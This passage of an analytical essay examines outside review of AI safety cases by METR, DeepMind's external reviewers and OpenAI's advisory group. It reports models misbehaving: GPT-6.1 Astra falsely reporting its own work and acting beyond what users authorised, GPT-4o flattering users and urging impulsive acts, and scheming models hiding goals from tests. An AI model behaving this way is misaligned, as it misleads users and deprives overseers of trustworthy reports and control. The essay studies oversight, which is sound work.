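| 2026, on the text of 3 March | 6 | 9 |

The number of issues may have fallen because Anthropic corrected its report, as a good review should make it do, or because Anthropic persuaded METR to drop sound objections. Outsiders cannot tell which happened in 2025. METR wrote that the published risk report addressed many of its issues, but it did not list the ones it dropped. Some issues in the final version were new, so more than eleven of the original 23 must have been removed.

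METR was more open in 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) in two versions. The earlier one covers the draft that Anthropic sent on 11 February. METR returned its comments on 25 February, Anthropic sent a revised text on 3 March, and METR finished an updated review the next day. Both versions end with a list of the issues METR removed from the earlier one: two significant issues, six minor ones, and one already resolved in private correspondence. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the February version because it covers the risk report as METR originally received it.

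Most of the removed issues were requests for a clearer or fuller argument, which a developer can meet by rewriting. METR had complained that two statements about risk lacked reasoning, that another passage conflated two claims, and that an argument about use inside Anthropic didn't apply to outside customers. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had mainly considered one stage of training as a possible source of dangerous goals. METR says that Anthropic's revised text added the information missing from the issue already resolved in private, and that METR's other changes were also responses to Anthropic's revisions.

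Two of the removals are harder to explain this way. In February METR raised a significant issue, asking Anthropic to specify, ideally in testable form, what capabilities sabotage would require. METR removed the issue in March but still complained in its summary of "a relative lack of falsifiable predictions" about which long tasks the model could perform. METR also removed a minor issue about the model's habit of explaining away incomplete work, but kept the same observation in an appendix on clearly misaligned behaviour. Perhaps the new wording resolved METR's objection to the particular passage but not a wider concern. Anyone who saw only the falling issue counts would think both concerns had gone.

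In its list, METR quotes the passages it had objected to but not the text that replaced them. For eight of the nine objections it removed, METR does not explain which revisions resolved them. If METR had printed each objection beside Anthropic's new wording, readers could judge whether METR was right to remove the objection.

In the February version, METR had already dropped three minor issues and downgraded another from significant to minor because of private explanations from Anthropic. The downgraded issue concerned a scan of the simulated tasks on which Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic had used an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, to score each task for whether it might encourage the new model to seek power. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* says that the scan failed on "a small minority" of tasks. Anthropic told METR that the figure was 4 per cent and that staff had done a basic check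 of those tasks themselves. It also shared the results of further scans.

This was new evidence, but Anthropic's risk report does not include much of what the company shared privately, and METR did not assess whether the report should have included it. On these points, the public has to trust METR's judgement that the evidence was good enough.

One of Anthropic's private explanations only partly reassured METR. Anthropic said that one safety test had methodological problems and that the model had probably performed worse than the risk report stated, which in this case would make the model less dangerous. METR became slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

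METR also kept its main objections. In both versions it was "Uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four key claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. It also kept a minor objection to a survey of 16 staff. But it moved from "Mostly agree" to "Agree" on another key claim, that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce such goals, and softened one of its remaining objections to that claim. In February METR wrote that Opus 4.6 differed enough from its predecessor that the older model's good behaviour offered no strong reassurance. In March it wrote only that the differences were "plausibly" large enough, and it no longer asked for experiments to support Anthropic's view.

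On balance, the issues seem to have been removed more because they were fixed than because the reviewers gave way. Most had an obvious fix, and the remaining objections include several that Anthropic could not have fixed by rewriting, such as missing measurements. There was also some softening, which nobody outside could have seen without the February version.

### Publication review and Anthropic's veto

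METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic read each review before release. In 2025 METR understood informally that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information and would not seek to approve METR's conclusions. Anthropic made no modifications, and METR reports that the process did not change its conclusions or tone.

Anthropic had more formal power in 2026. METR disclosed in its review that Anthropic had a general right to veto publication while the two organisations were piloting the process. Anthropic did not use the veto. The publication review led METR to reword one minor issue to reveal less about how the training of Opus 4.6 differed from that of its predecessor, and METR says the lost detail did not matter to any major conclusion. Anthropic also allowed METR to say publicly, throughout, that a review was under way. This gave Anthropic a reason not to use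 the veto, because people would have noticed if the review never appeared. METR wants future publication reviews to cover redactions only.

A veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it. A reviewer who knows that the company can suppress her whole document has a reason to leave out a harsh sentence she would keep if the company could remove only confidential details. She might cut it before anyone else sees a draft, so no list of removed issues would include it. METR's reviews contain no sign that this happened, but they would not be expected to show one even if it had.

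Anthropic also gave METR some influence over what it published. In 2025 it asked METR to comment publicly on whether the redactions in the risk report were justified and whether they hid anything relevant to METR's disagreements. METR generally approved of the redactions but recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted information about how it had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between models, and Anthropic added details to the public text. METR also found the five redactions in the 2026 report reasonable overall, though it would have labelled one differently and thought Anthropic could publish part of another with little downside. An outsider's opinion on whether a redaction matters is useful because readers cannot see the redacted text.

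### Reviewing DeepMind's safety case from outside

Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need two abilities to cause severe harm this way: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then argued from tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them, and so could not cause severe harm by scheming. This conclusion follows from the two premises, so the safety case depends on whether they are true.

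*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work in total. DeepMind clarified the safety case's main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The paper mentions no agreement that would have let the company edit or block it.

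The team followed Assurance 2.0, whose goal is to leave no credible doubt that could change a safety case's conclusion. Each reviewer first read the document alone and noted concerns. The team then examined the scope of the safety case, modelled the system it covered and worked out how such a system might cause harm. Two members each took one branch of the argument, checked the logic of every step and then criticised each other's work.

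The reviewers recorded their doubts as a list of defeaters and marked each one on the step of the argument it threatened. A developer cannot easily answer a specific defeater with general reassurance, and later readers of the safety case can check whether anyone addressed it.

The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify deployment. Throughout the review, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the developer's confirmation bias. This approach may also reduce deference within a review team, because a junior member whose job is to build the opposing argument can disagree with a senior colleague without seeming disloyal.

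### What the DeepMind reviewers found

Some of the problems were in the main claim itself. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The safety case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether that meant certain teams at DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Gmail. They also didn't know whether "the model" included the tools and software that staff might connect to it. The same uncertainty would have undermined the test of the coding assistant.

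The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had supported it by arguing that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. In response, the reviewers cited two accidents that required no concealment. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and led to losses of over $460 million.

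The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold. DeepMind could also reply that its claim was about deliberate sabotage, which people are more likely to notice and stop than an honest mistake. The CrowdStrike accident is still a problem for DeepMind's argument, because a single change that got past ordinary controls did enormous damage.

The reviewers weighed the test results by asking how much more likely the results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They published no figures because any figures would be highly subjective, but an invented example shows the reasoning. Suppose a model that lacks an ability fails a set of tests 90 per cent of the time, and a model that has the ability still fails 60 per cent of the time because the tests are narrow. If someone starts out 50 per cent confident that a model lacks the ability, seeing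 it fail should raise that confidence only a little, to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent.

The reviewers reached a similar verdict on DeepMind's evidence. They thought the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do the particular tasks DeepMind had set, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. One counter-case developed this criticism. Another argued that DeepMind had not explained in practical terms how its staff would oversee the model. The third argued that product tests can never be enough for a system capable of severe harm, and that a developer also needs evidence about its own organisation and working methods, as aviation and nuclear companies do.

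Because their access was limited, the reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case in a deployment decision or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which would be too severe for an exploratory paper. They also did not know whether DeepMind had an unpublished hazard analysis or system description, so they spent time constructing their own. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing documents before going further.

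The reviewers credit Assurance 2.0 with helping them find these problems, but one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped devise the method, and they did not compare it with another way of reviewing the same document. They acknowledge that formally weighing the evidence was a valuable exercise but that its outputs were not directly useful. They also had a reason to be tactful, even though DeepMind had so little influence over them. They worried that published criticism might discourage companies from sharing safety cases, and they took care to keep theirs constructive.

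### Access and distance

METR caught the wrong answer about training pressure because it could ask Anthropic for details. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's published safety case could not have found an error of that kind, because a mistaken belief inside the company might not have been visible in the text.

The DeepMind reviewers had more freedom to reject the developer's picture of the problem. METR mostly worked through Anthropic's own key claims and its list of routes to catastrophe, rating each one as the company had framed it. The DeepMind reviewers drew up their own routes, including some that involved ordinary unreliability and human error rather than scheming. METR sometimes went beyond Anthropic's framing too. In 2026 it noticed that Anthropic had left out a condition stated in the 2025 report, namely that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, and asked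 the company to restore it.

A review team could have both advantages if it wrote its own list of routes to harm before opening the confidential files. The main obstacle is time. The DeepMind review took three months, while METR completed its updated review only three weeks after receiving the Opus 4.6 report.

### Editorial independence in METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR negotiated better terms for a larger project in early 2026, which assessed whether AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what confidential information METR could publish. The companies had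 no right to approve the public report, but they all received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response, for accuracy or to add information.

The companies still had considerable influence, which METR described in the report. Any company could withdraw silently any time before it approved the release of its confidential information. METR offered this option because its work depends on good relations with the companies. For the same reason, METR was fairly reluctant to contest redactions, and it told readers about a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

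METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. Cutting such a claim is ordinary good editing, but METR lists these cuts among the effects of its working relationships and does not mention applying the same test to flattering claims. If only unflattering claims must pass this test, the report will be somewhat more favorable than the evidence supports, even if every sentence is accurate. METR stands by its conclusions, and its disclosure at least lets readers take the practice into account.

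METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. An evaluator that takes no fee can still feel this pressure, because it cannot examine a company's unreleased models without the company's consent and may fear losing access.

### Who approves Anthropic's reviewers

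Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, includes rules for external review. The version that took effect on 8 July has separate provisions on the selection of reviewers, the timing of their work and their access, and the contents of their reviews.

The rules on selecting reviewers matter most for deference, because a company that chooses its own reviewer can choose a lenient one. In April 2026 Anthropic revised its rules so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint members of the company's board, can request an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. Anthropic still proposes the names, so this works only if the trustees are willing to reject one. They may find that difficult if most of what they know about a reviewer comes from Anthropic. The revision also requires the company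 to brief them regularly, which should make them better informed but could also make them more reliant on its account.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version of the policy by the research organisation GovAI, describes the risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting. The trust's approval does not remove that problem. Even a reviewer with no ties to Anthropic would start from the company's own account of its models, and would need enough access to question that account and enough time to interview more than one employee.

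## Anthropic's staff survey: five dissenting answers that changed

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed AI R&D-4, a capability threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. A model crosses it if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had built automated tests to show that its models could not do this, but Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of them for the results to rule it out. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, which describes its abilities and safety tests, the decision rested mainly on a survey of sixteen technical staff. Their answers went to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the ruling together with the chief executive, so the staff were advising their own leadership about their employer's newest product.

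### From five of sixteen to none

Anthropic asked whether the model would probably become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it run programs, keep notes and work through long tasks). Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

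Anthropic then contacted the last five directly. It explains in the system card that several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or reporting that it barely sped up their own work. Anthropic concluded that each of the five had either become more pessimistic on reflection or been thinking of an easier or different threshold. Its summary gives the result as 0 of 16. The system card gives the original split about a page later, but the *Sabotage Risk Report* reproduces only the summary.

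There was a good reason to ask questions. Somebody who thinks a model can't manage a week's work should not also think it can replace a researcher. But only "several" of the five had given such answers, and Anthropic contacted all five. It describes no similar check on the eleven who said no, although a no from someone who reported an enormous gain in productivity would have been just as puzzling. (Estimates of that gain ranged from 30 to 700 per cent.)

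In its March review of the sabotage report, METR objected that "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the result. It also thought that contacting the people who had answered yes might have pressured them to change their answers, though it was very uncertain how much this mattered without a fuller description of the conversations. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, likewise saw clear potential for groupthink and professional or social pressure.

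Neither had evidence that anyone had pressured the five employees. METR later received summaries of the follow-ups and found no reason to suspect strong pressure, but a summary written by the company is a poor record of how a conversation felt to the employee.

### Why questioning one side biases the count

A one-sided follow-up can distort a result even if every conversation is honest. In an invented example, four of sixteen employees believe the model could replace a junior researcher and twelve do not. A quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. One believer says no and three sceptics say yes, so the first count is six yes answers.

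The company now talks to those six. The three sceptics correct their answers and the three believers keep theirs, so the count falls to three. The fourth believer is still counted as a no because nobody has talked to her. If the company had talked to all sixteen, the count would have been four.

In this example, three is closer to the truth than six, so the follow-up helped. But it could only lower the count. When a company uses a survey to rule out a danger, any mistakes that remain after such a follow-up make the danger look smaller.

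Second thoughts have the same effect. An employee who puts the chance at 55 per cent may lower it to 45 after talking it over, and a colleague who starts at 45 may raise it to 55. If only the first employee has that conversation, the survey loses a yes without gaining one from the colleague.

If all five yeses were mistakes, about 31 per cent of the sixteen got the question wrong. If believers were equally likely to answer no by mistake, the chance that two believers both did so is about 10 per cent (0.31 × 0.31). So if the conversations with the five were honest, Anthropic is unlikely to have missed more than one or two believers by talking only to them. If some of the five gave way without being persuaded, the number could be higher, and the published figures would not show it. Anthropic could have guarded against both problems by having someone outside the management line put the same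 neutral questions to all sixteen.

### What five of sixteen would have told the decision-maker

Five of sixteen is 31 per cent. If the sixteen had been a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of Anthropic's technical staff who would answer yes would be about 11 to 59 per cent. Even none of sixteen would be compatible with a true share of up to about 21 per cent. The sample wasn't random, since Anthropic deliberately mixed heavy users of the model with people from general research channels and infrastructure roles. It did so because it had previously surveyed mainly heavy users and worried that their work might be unusually easy to automate. However, Anthropic acknowledges that people who rarely use a model are less able to judge it.

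The original count would not have settled the matter by itself. Anthropic had set no pass mark in advance, but it expected a model at the threshold to get many yeses across most or all of its research areas. Five yeses would probably have fallen short of that. The Responsible Scaling Officer would still have learned from them that the staff disagreed and that two people thought the model was already good enough. The obvious next step would have been to find out what those two worked on, because a model could replace researchers in one area well before it could in the others.

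It's hard to argue that Anthropic changed the count to escape an obligation. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to meet a security standard it already applied to Opus 4.6, and argue in writing that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic said the model was in a "gray zone" and chose to meet the second requirement anyway by writing the *Sabotage Risk Report*. It also had some other evidence for its ruling, from a preliminary look at how staff used the model. Opus 4.6 had failed many real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

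### METR's review of May 2026

The survey mattered more in Anthropic's separate *Risk Report* of February 2026, where it was the main evidence about what Opus 4.6 could do. In that report, Anthropic argued there was a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR began reviewing that part of the report on 6 March and published its conclusions in May.

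According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in correspondence that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short, so not all five answers had changed. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". In the *Risk Report*, however, it had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR considered this inaccurate and thought the report should have said that fifteen people put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and one had not directly answered.

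METR itself wrote in March that all five respondents had changed their answers to negative ones, evidently relying on Anthropic's account in the system card. Only a second review, with more detail about the follow-up, corrected the mistake.

METR treated the possible pressure on the five as a minor issue. It rated the answer options a significant issue, because a claim of very low risk needs evidence that the chance is far below one half, and the lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all sixteen people had put the chance at 40 per cent, which is a serious possibility, the result would have been 0 of 16, the same as if they had all put it at 1 per cent.

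The wording may also have nudged people towards answering no. Anthropic told respondents at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out. It put the key question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so anyone who answered yes was contradicting the company's expectation, stated above the question. METR thought this might anchor people towards understating what the model could do, but rated the problem minor.

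METR raised two further objections that would apply even to a neutral survey with a thousand respondents. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects accurately. It especially doubted respondents' guesses about what a model they had hardly used could do with better scaffolding. It also argued that AI could dramatically speed up AI research without fully replacing a researcher. If models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, every respondent could truthfully answer no while progress accelerated dangerously.

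METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It would likely have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the *Risk Report*. It was persuaded mostly by outside evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. Much of this evidence arrived after the release. It supports Anthropic's estimate of the risk, but it can't show that the survey was an adequate basis for the decision in February.

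According to METR, Anthropic responded by planning corrections. METR expected it to disclose the missing answer and to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements in scaffolding, a qualification Anthropic had omitted. METR prepared an updated review without those two objections but recommended that people read the original. Both versions include the objections about pressure, wording and the range of answers.

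Ruling out capabilities remained difficult. Webull, an investor news service, reports that Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, but with less confidence because its most concrete tests were ceasing to register improvements. By then Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic merged into production. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of the August report.

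### How a Delphi panel would have handled the disagreement

METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording, in which staff could give any percentage or at least choose an option such as "less than 1 per cent". The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, includes the percentages and adds a procedure for handling disagreement. It has four steps:

1. Each expert privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it.
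2. A facilitator sends everyone the range of estimates and the reasons, without names. Experts with unusually high or unusually low figures explain them.
3. Each expert privately revises the estimate or keeps it. The group may repeat the exchange until the answers settle.
4. The facilitator reports a typical estimate, usually the median, together with the remaining spread.

The second step would have made the most difference at Anthropic. If five people had been thinking of an easier threshold, their written reasons would have shown it, and the facilitator could have sent a clearer definition to all sixteen. Anyone who had been thinking of a harder threshold could then have corrected that mistake too.

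An invented example shows what the decision-maker would gain. Sixteen employees first estimate the percentage chance that the model will reach the threshold: 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 15, 20, 20, 30, 40, 45, 60, 60, 60, 80 and 90. After reading the reasons and a clearer definition, the five employees with the highest estimates lower them to 30, 40, 45, 45 and 70. But the employee who first answered 40 goes up to 55 after reading a colleague's account of a task the model completed alone.

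| | Above 50 per cent | Median | Middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 5 of 16 | 25% | 10–60% |
| Only the five revise | 1 of 16 | 25% | 10–42.5% |
| Everyone may revise | 2 of 16 | 25% | 10–45% |

The number of yeses drops sharply, but the median doesn't change. A count of people above 50 per cent exaggerates small changes near that line and misses large ones elsewhere. An executive who read that the typical estimate was 25 per cent, with two people still above 50, would be unlikely to conclude that the staff had ruled the capability out.

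Anonymity is limited among sixteen colleagues, who may recognise each other's arguments and writing. A facilitator from outside the company would help, particularly if managers never saw who had written what. Agreement in later rounds can also come from conformity, as it did among the medical faculty who moved their scores towards invented ones. The facilitator should therefore report the first estimates as well as the last. A Delphi panel also can't make up for a badly chosen question. If the sixteen were asked only about full automation, even careful estimates wouldn't address METR's point about acceleration without full automation.

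### Replacing the experts with language models

Barrett, Fox and colleagues proposed in 2025 that language models could replace the experts on a Delphi panel to estimate probabilities for the individual claims at the bottom of a safety case. Outsiders find such estimates hard to trust when they come from human judgement, because nobody can repeat the process or see all the reasoning behind it. With models as the panellists, a reviewer could rerun the panel and read what each one wrote.

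They applied the method to doubts about a safety case for cyber misuse. They considered the approach reproducible and potentially more transparent than a human panel, and thought it was worth investigating further. Producing estimates was useful in itself because it could lead to improvements in the safety case.

A panel of models would remove one cause of deference, because a model has no promotion to lose and no manager who will ask it to clarify an inconvenient answer. But it may still give too much weight to whoever wrote the argument. Experts who tested Opus 4.6 on biology for Anthropic complained of sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user), overconfidence and invented citations. Reviewing a safety case is a different task, but sycophancy and overconfidence would also make a model a poor reviewer.

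Hiding the panellists' names from each other doesn't stop them from deferring to the developer, whose name and reputation are in the document they all read. Researchers could test for this authority bias by adapting the experiment with the Nobel laureate's manuscript. They would give several models the same safety argument under a famous laboratory's name, an unknown company's name and no name, then compare the probabilities the models give. Models suit this experiment better than people because a researcher can start each one afresh and repeat the comparison hundreds of times.

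Repeating a panel also doesn't make it more independent. Ten copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people with different training. Anthropic used a single Claude model to scan training tasks for incentives to seek power, and METR recommended using several different language models for important reviews, ideally with people checking their judgements.

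## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the overruled GPT-4o testers

Anthropic surveyed its staff because its tests could no longer settle a question. OpenAI has a permanent body for such judgements, the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence about a new model and advises the company's leaders before launch. But the group deals only with the most severe risks, and OpenAI apparently did not involve it when overruling the GPT-4o testers. In April 2025, OpenAI launched a ChatGPT update although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. It began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout.

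### How OpenAI reviews a launch

The group's rules are in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September it was still applying the framework to its new model GPT-6 Astra, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows.

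The framework concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks capabilities in three areas that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before launch, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

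Before a launch, OpenAI's staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The advisory group reads it and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the results are unclear, the group can ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside specialists. For a model over a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. Together the two reports contain much of the same information as a safety case. OpenAI doesn't specify which teams write them, but both the writers and the reviewers work for the company. The group may seek an independent expert's opinion but doesn't have to.

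After reading the Safeguards Report, the group can recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or conclude that the protections are inadequate and propose better ones or a different kind of launch. OpenAI wants these proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is understandable for a company that launches models often, but it means reviewers are expected to consider the disruption their objections would cause before the leadership hears them, and they may soften those objections as a result.

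### Who appoints the group and who can overrule it

OpenAI's announcement of the framework described the group as "a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders". The leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for one year, and the leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI says the aim is to combine experience with fresh perspectives, but the short terms also let the leadership replace a persistent objector when the term ends. By the definition NASA uses for software review, the group has little managerial independence.

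The group makes recommendations to the leadership, which has the final say and can reject them, accept any remaining risk and approve a launch. The leadership can also decide without the group taking part, because OpenAI did not want members to "filibuster" a decision by never finishing their review. That power could be useful in an emergency, when the leadership might need to withdraw a model within hours. But OpenAI does not limit it to emergencies, and the framework has a separate fast-track procedure for urgent risks.

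If members disagree, the chair makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI sets no voting rule. In a group of seven, the chair could recommend a launch to the leadership even if four members thought the safeguards were inadequate. The leadership would receive the reasons for that recommendation, but OpenAI does not require the chair to say that most of the group opposed it.

OpenAI commits to documenting the reports the group receives, along with the group's decision and reasoning. It does not mention recording votes, minority opinions or unanswered doubts, whereas NASA has a written process for recording dissents. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, and can raise concerns about how the company applies the framework under a separate policy. A member who loses an argument could therefore file a complaint, but that is a much bigger step than adding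 a paragraph to a report the group already has to write.

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI gives it "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. When OpenAI made the committee independent, Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported that it could delay a release until the model met safety criteria. These are real powers, and the committee's members do not depend on the chief executive for their positions as the advisory group's members do. But if the advisory group's recommendation looks unanimous, the committee has little reason to investigate, and it would have to ask the group's members individually to learn that they had disagreed.

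### The GPT-4o testers

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since its launch the previous May. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff tested each candidate update with offline evaluations, which score the model on fixed sets of questions, and safety evaluations, which could block a launch but mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Experienced model designers talked to the new version and judged how it felt to use, which the company informally called "vibe checks". A small number of users also tried the update in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions of a product.

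The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI considered holding back the update based on these impressions alone, but decided to launch it because of the positive signals from users.

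The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. On 2 May it published its account and said the launch had been "the wrong call".

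OpenAI does not mention the Safety Advisory Group in that account. The group probably had no part in the decision, since the Preparedness Framework covers only launches that could plausibly cross a threshold for severe harm, and an update to a chatbot's personality would not normally qualify. The testers therefore reported their impressions through a process that did not treat concerns about the model's general behaviour as formal grounds for stopping a launch.

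### How favourable numbers defeated a correct doubt

Unlike the anaesthesia trainees who gave way to a supervisor, OpenAI's testers stated their doubt, and the company considered it before deciding that the numbers were more persuasive. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, saw that decision as the biggest mistake in the episode. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a senior person silenced the testers, but OpenAI writes "we" throughout and doesn't say who made the decision or what the testers thought of it. Rank may therefore have played some part.

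The offline evaluations and A/B tests were much weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so a sycophantic model could still do well on the offline evaluations. The A/B tests had a worse problem, because people often enjoy flattery. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it later said had probably amplified the sycophancy. Its A/B tests measured success with the same kind of ratings, so users' approval could show only that the training had produced answers they liked, whether or not those answers were good for them.

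An invented example shows how to weigh the A/B test against the testers' remark. Suppose OpenAI initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the update has a serious behavioural fault. Users would like a faulty, flattering update 90 per cent of the time and a sound one 80 per cent of the time. A good A/B result should then slightly raise the chance of a fault, to (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 33 per cent. Now suppose the testers would describe a faulty update as slightly off 60 per cent of the time and a sound one 20 per cent of the time. If their reactions are otherwise independent of the users', their remark raises the chance of a fault to about 59 per cent.

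The result depends on the testers' record. If they complained about half of all sound updates, their remark would raise the figure only to about 37 per cent. OpenAI has not published how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't say how much weight their unease deserved. A company that stopped every launch over a vague feeling would release very little, but OpenAI could have postponed this one for a few days and asked the testers for the conversations that had bothered them.

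Those conversations might have produced a proper defeater, such as "Users reward flattery, so their approval can't show that the model doesn't flatter them." That objection applies directly to the A/B evidence, whereas "this feels slightly off" doesn't identify any step in the argument for launch. Staff could have tested the objection by giving the old and new versions the same hundred bad business plans and counting how often each version praised them. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the launch process.

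The testers needed someone whose job was to turn their impression into a question the company had to answer before launch. Secret ballots and a flatter hierarchy would have helped them little, because they had already spoken up.

### What OpenAI promised to change

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination (invented facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would explicitly approve the model's behaviour for each launch, and would block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions, add tests for sycophancy, and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests. Some launches would have an extra trial phase in which volunteers gave OpenAI direct feedback. OpenAI would also announce even small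 updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's commitment to act on qualitative signals addresses the failure, since under it the testers' unease could have stopped the update without any supporting score. But OpenAI did not specify who would weigh such impressions against favourable numbers, or promise the testers a written answer if it launched anyway. A manager could give the testers' judgement more weight than in April and still overrule it without recording why.

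### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI did cancel a release after internal testing. Its researchers had raised safety concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the new model gave more false accounts of what it had and hadn't done than its predecessor, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. She said it also went beyond what users had authorised, continuing with tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

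OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat deception, among other problems, as grounds for blocking a launch, and here it kept the promise. But the evidence was very different from the testers' remark about GPT-4o. The model had performed worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. The researchers' concerns agreed with those test results, so OpenAI did not have to choose between them. The decision shows that OpenAI will give up a release over bad test results, but it is little evidence of what the company would do if its testers were uneasy about a model that scored well.

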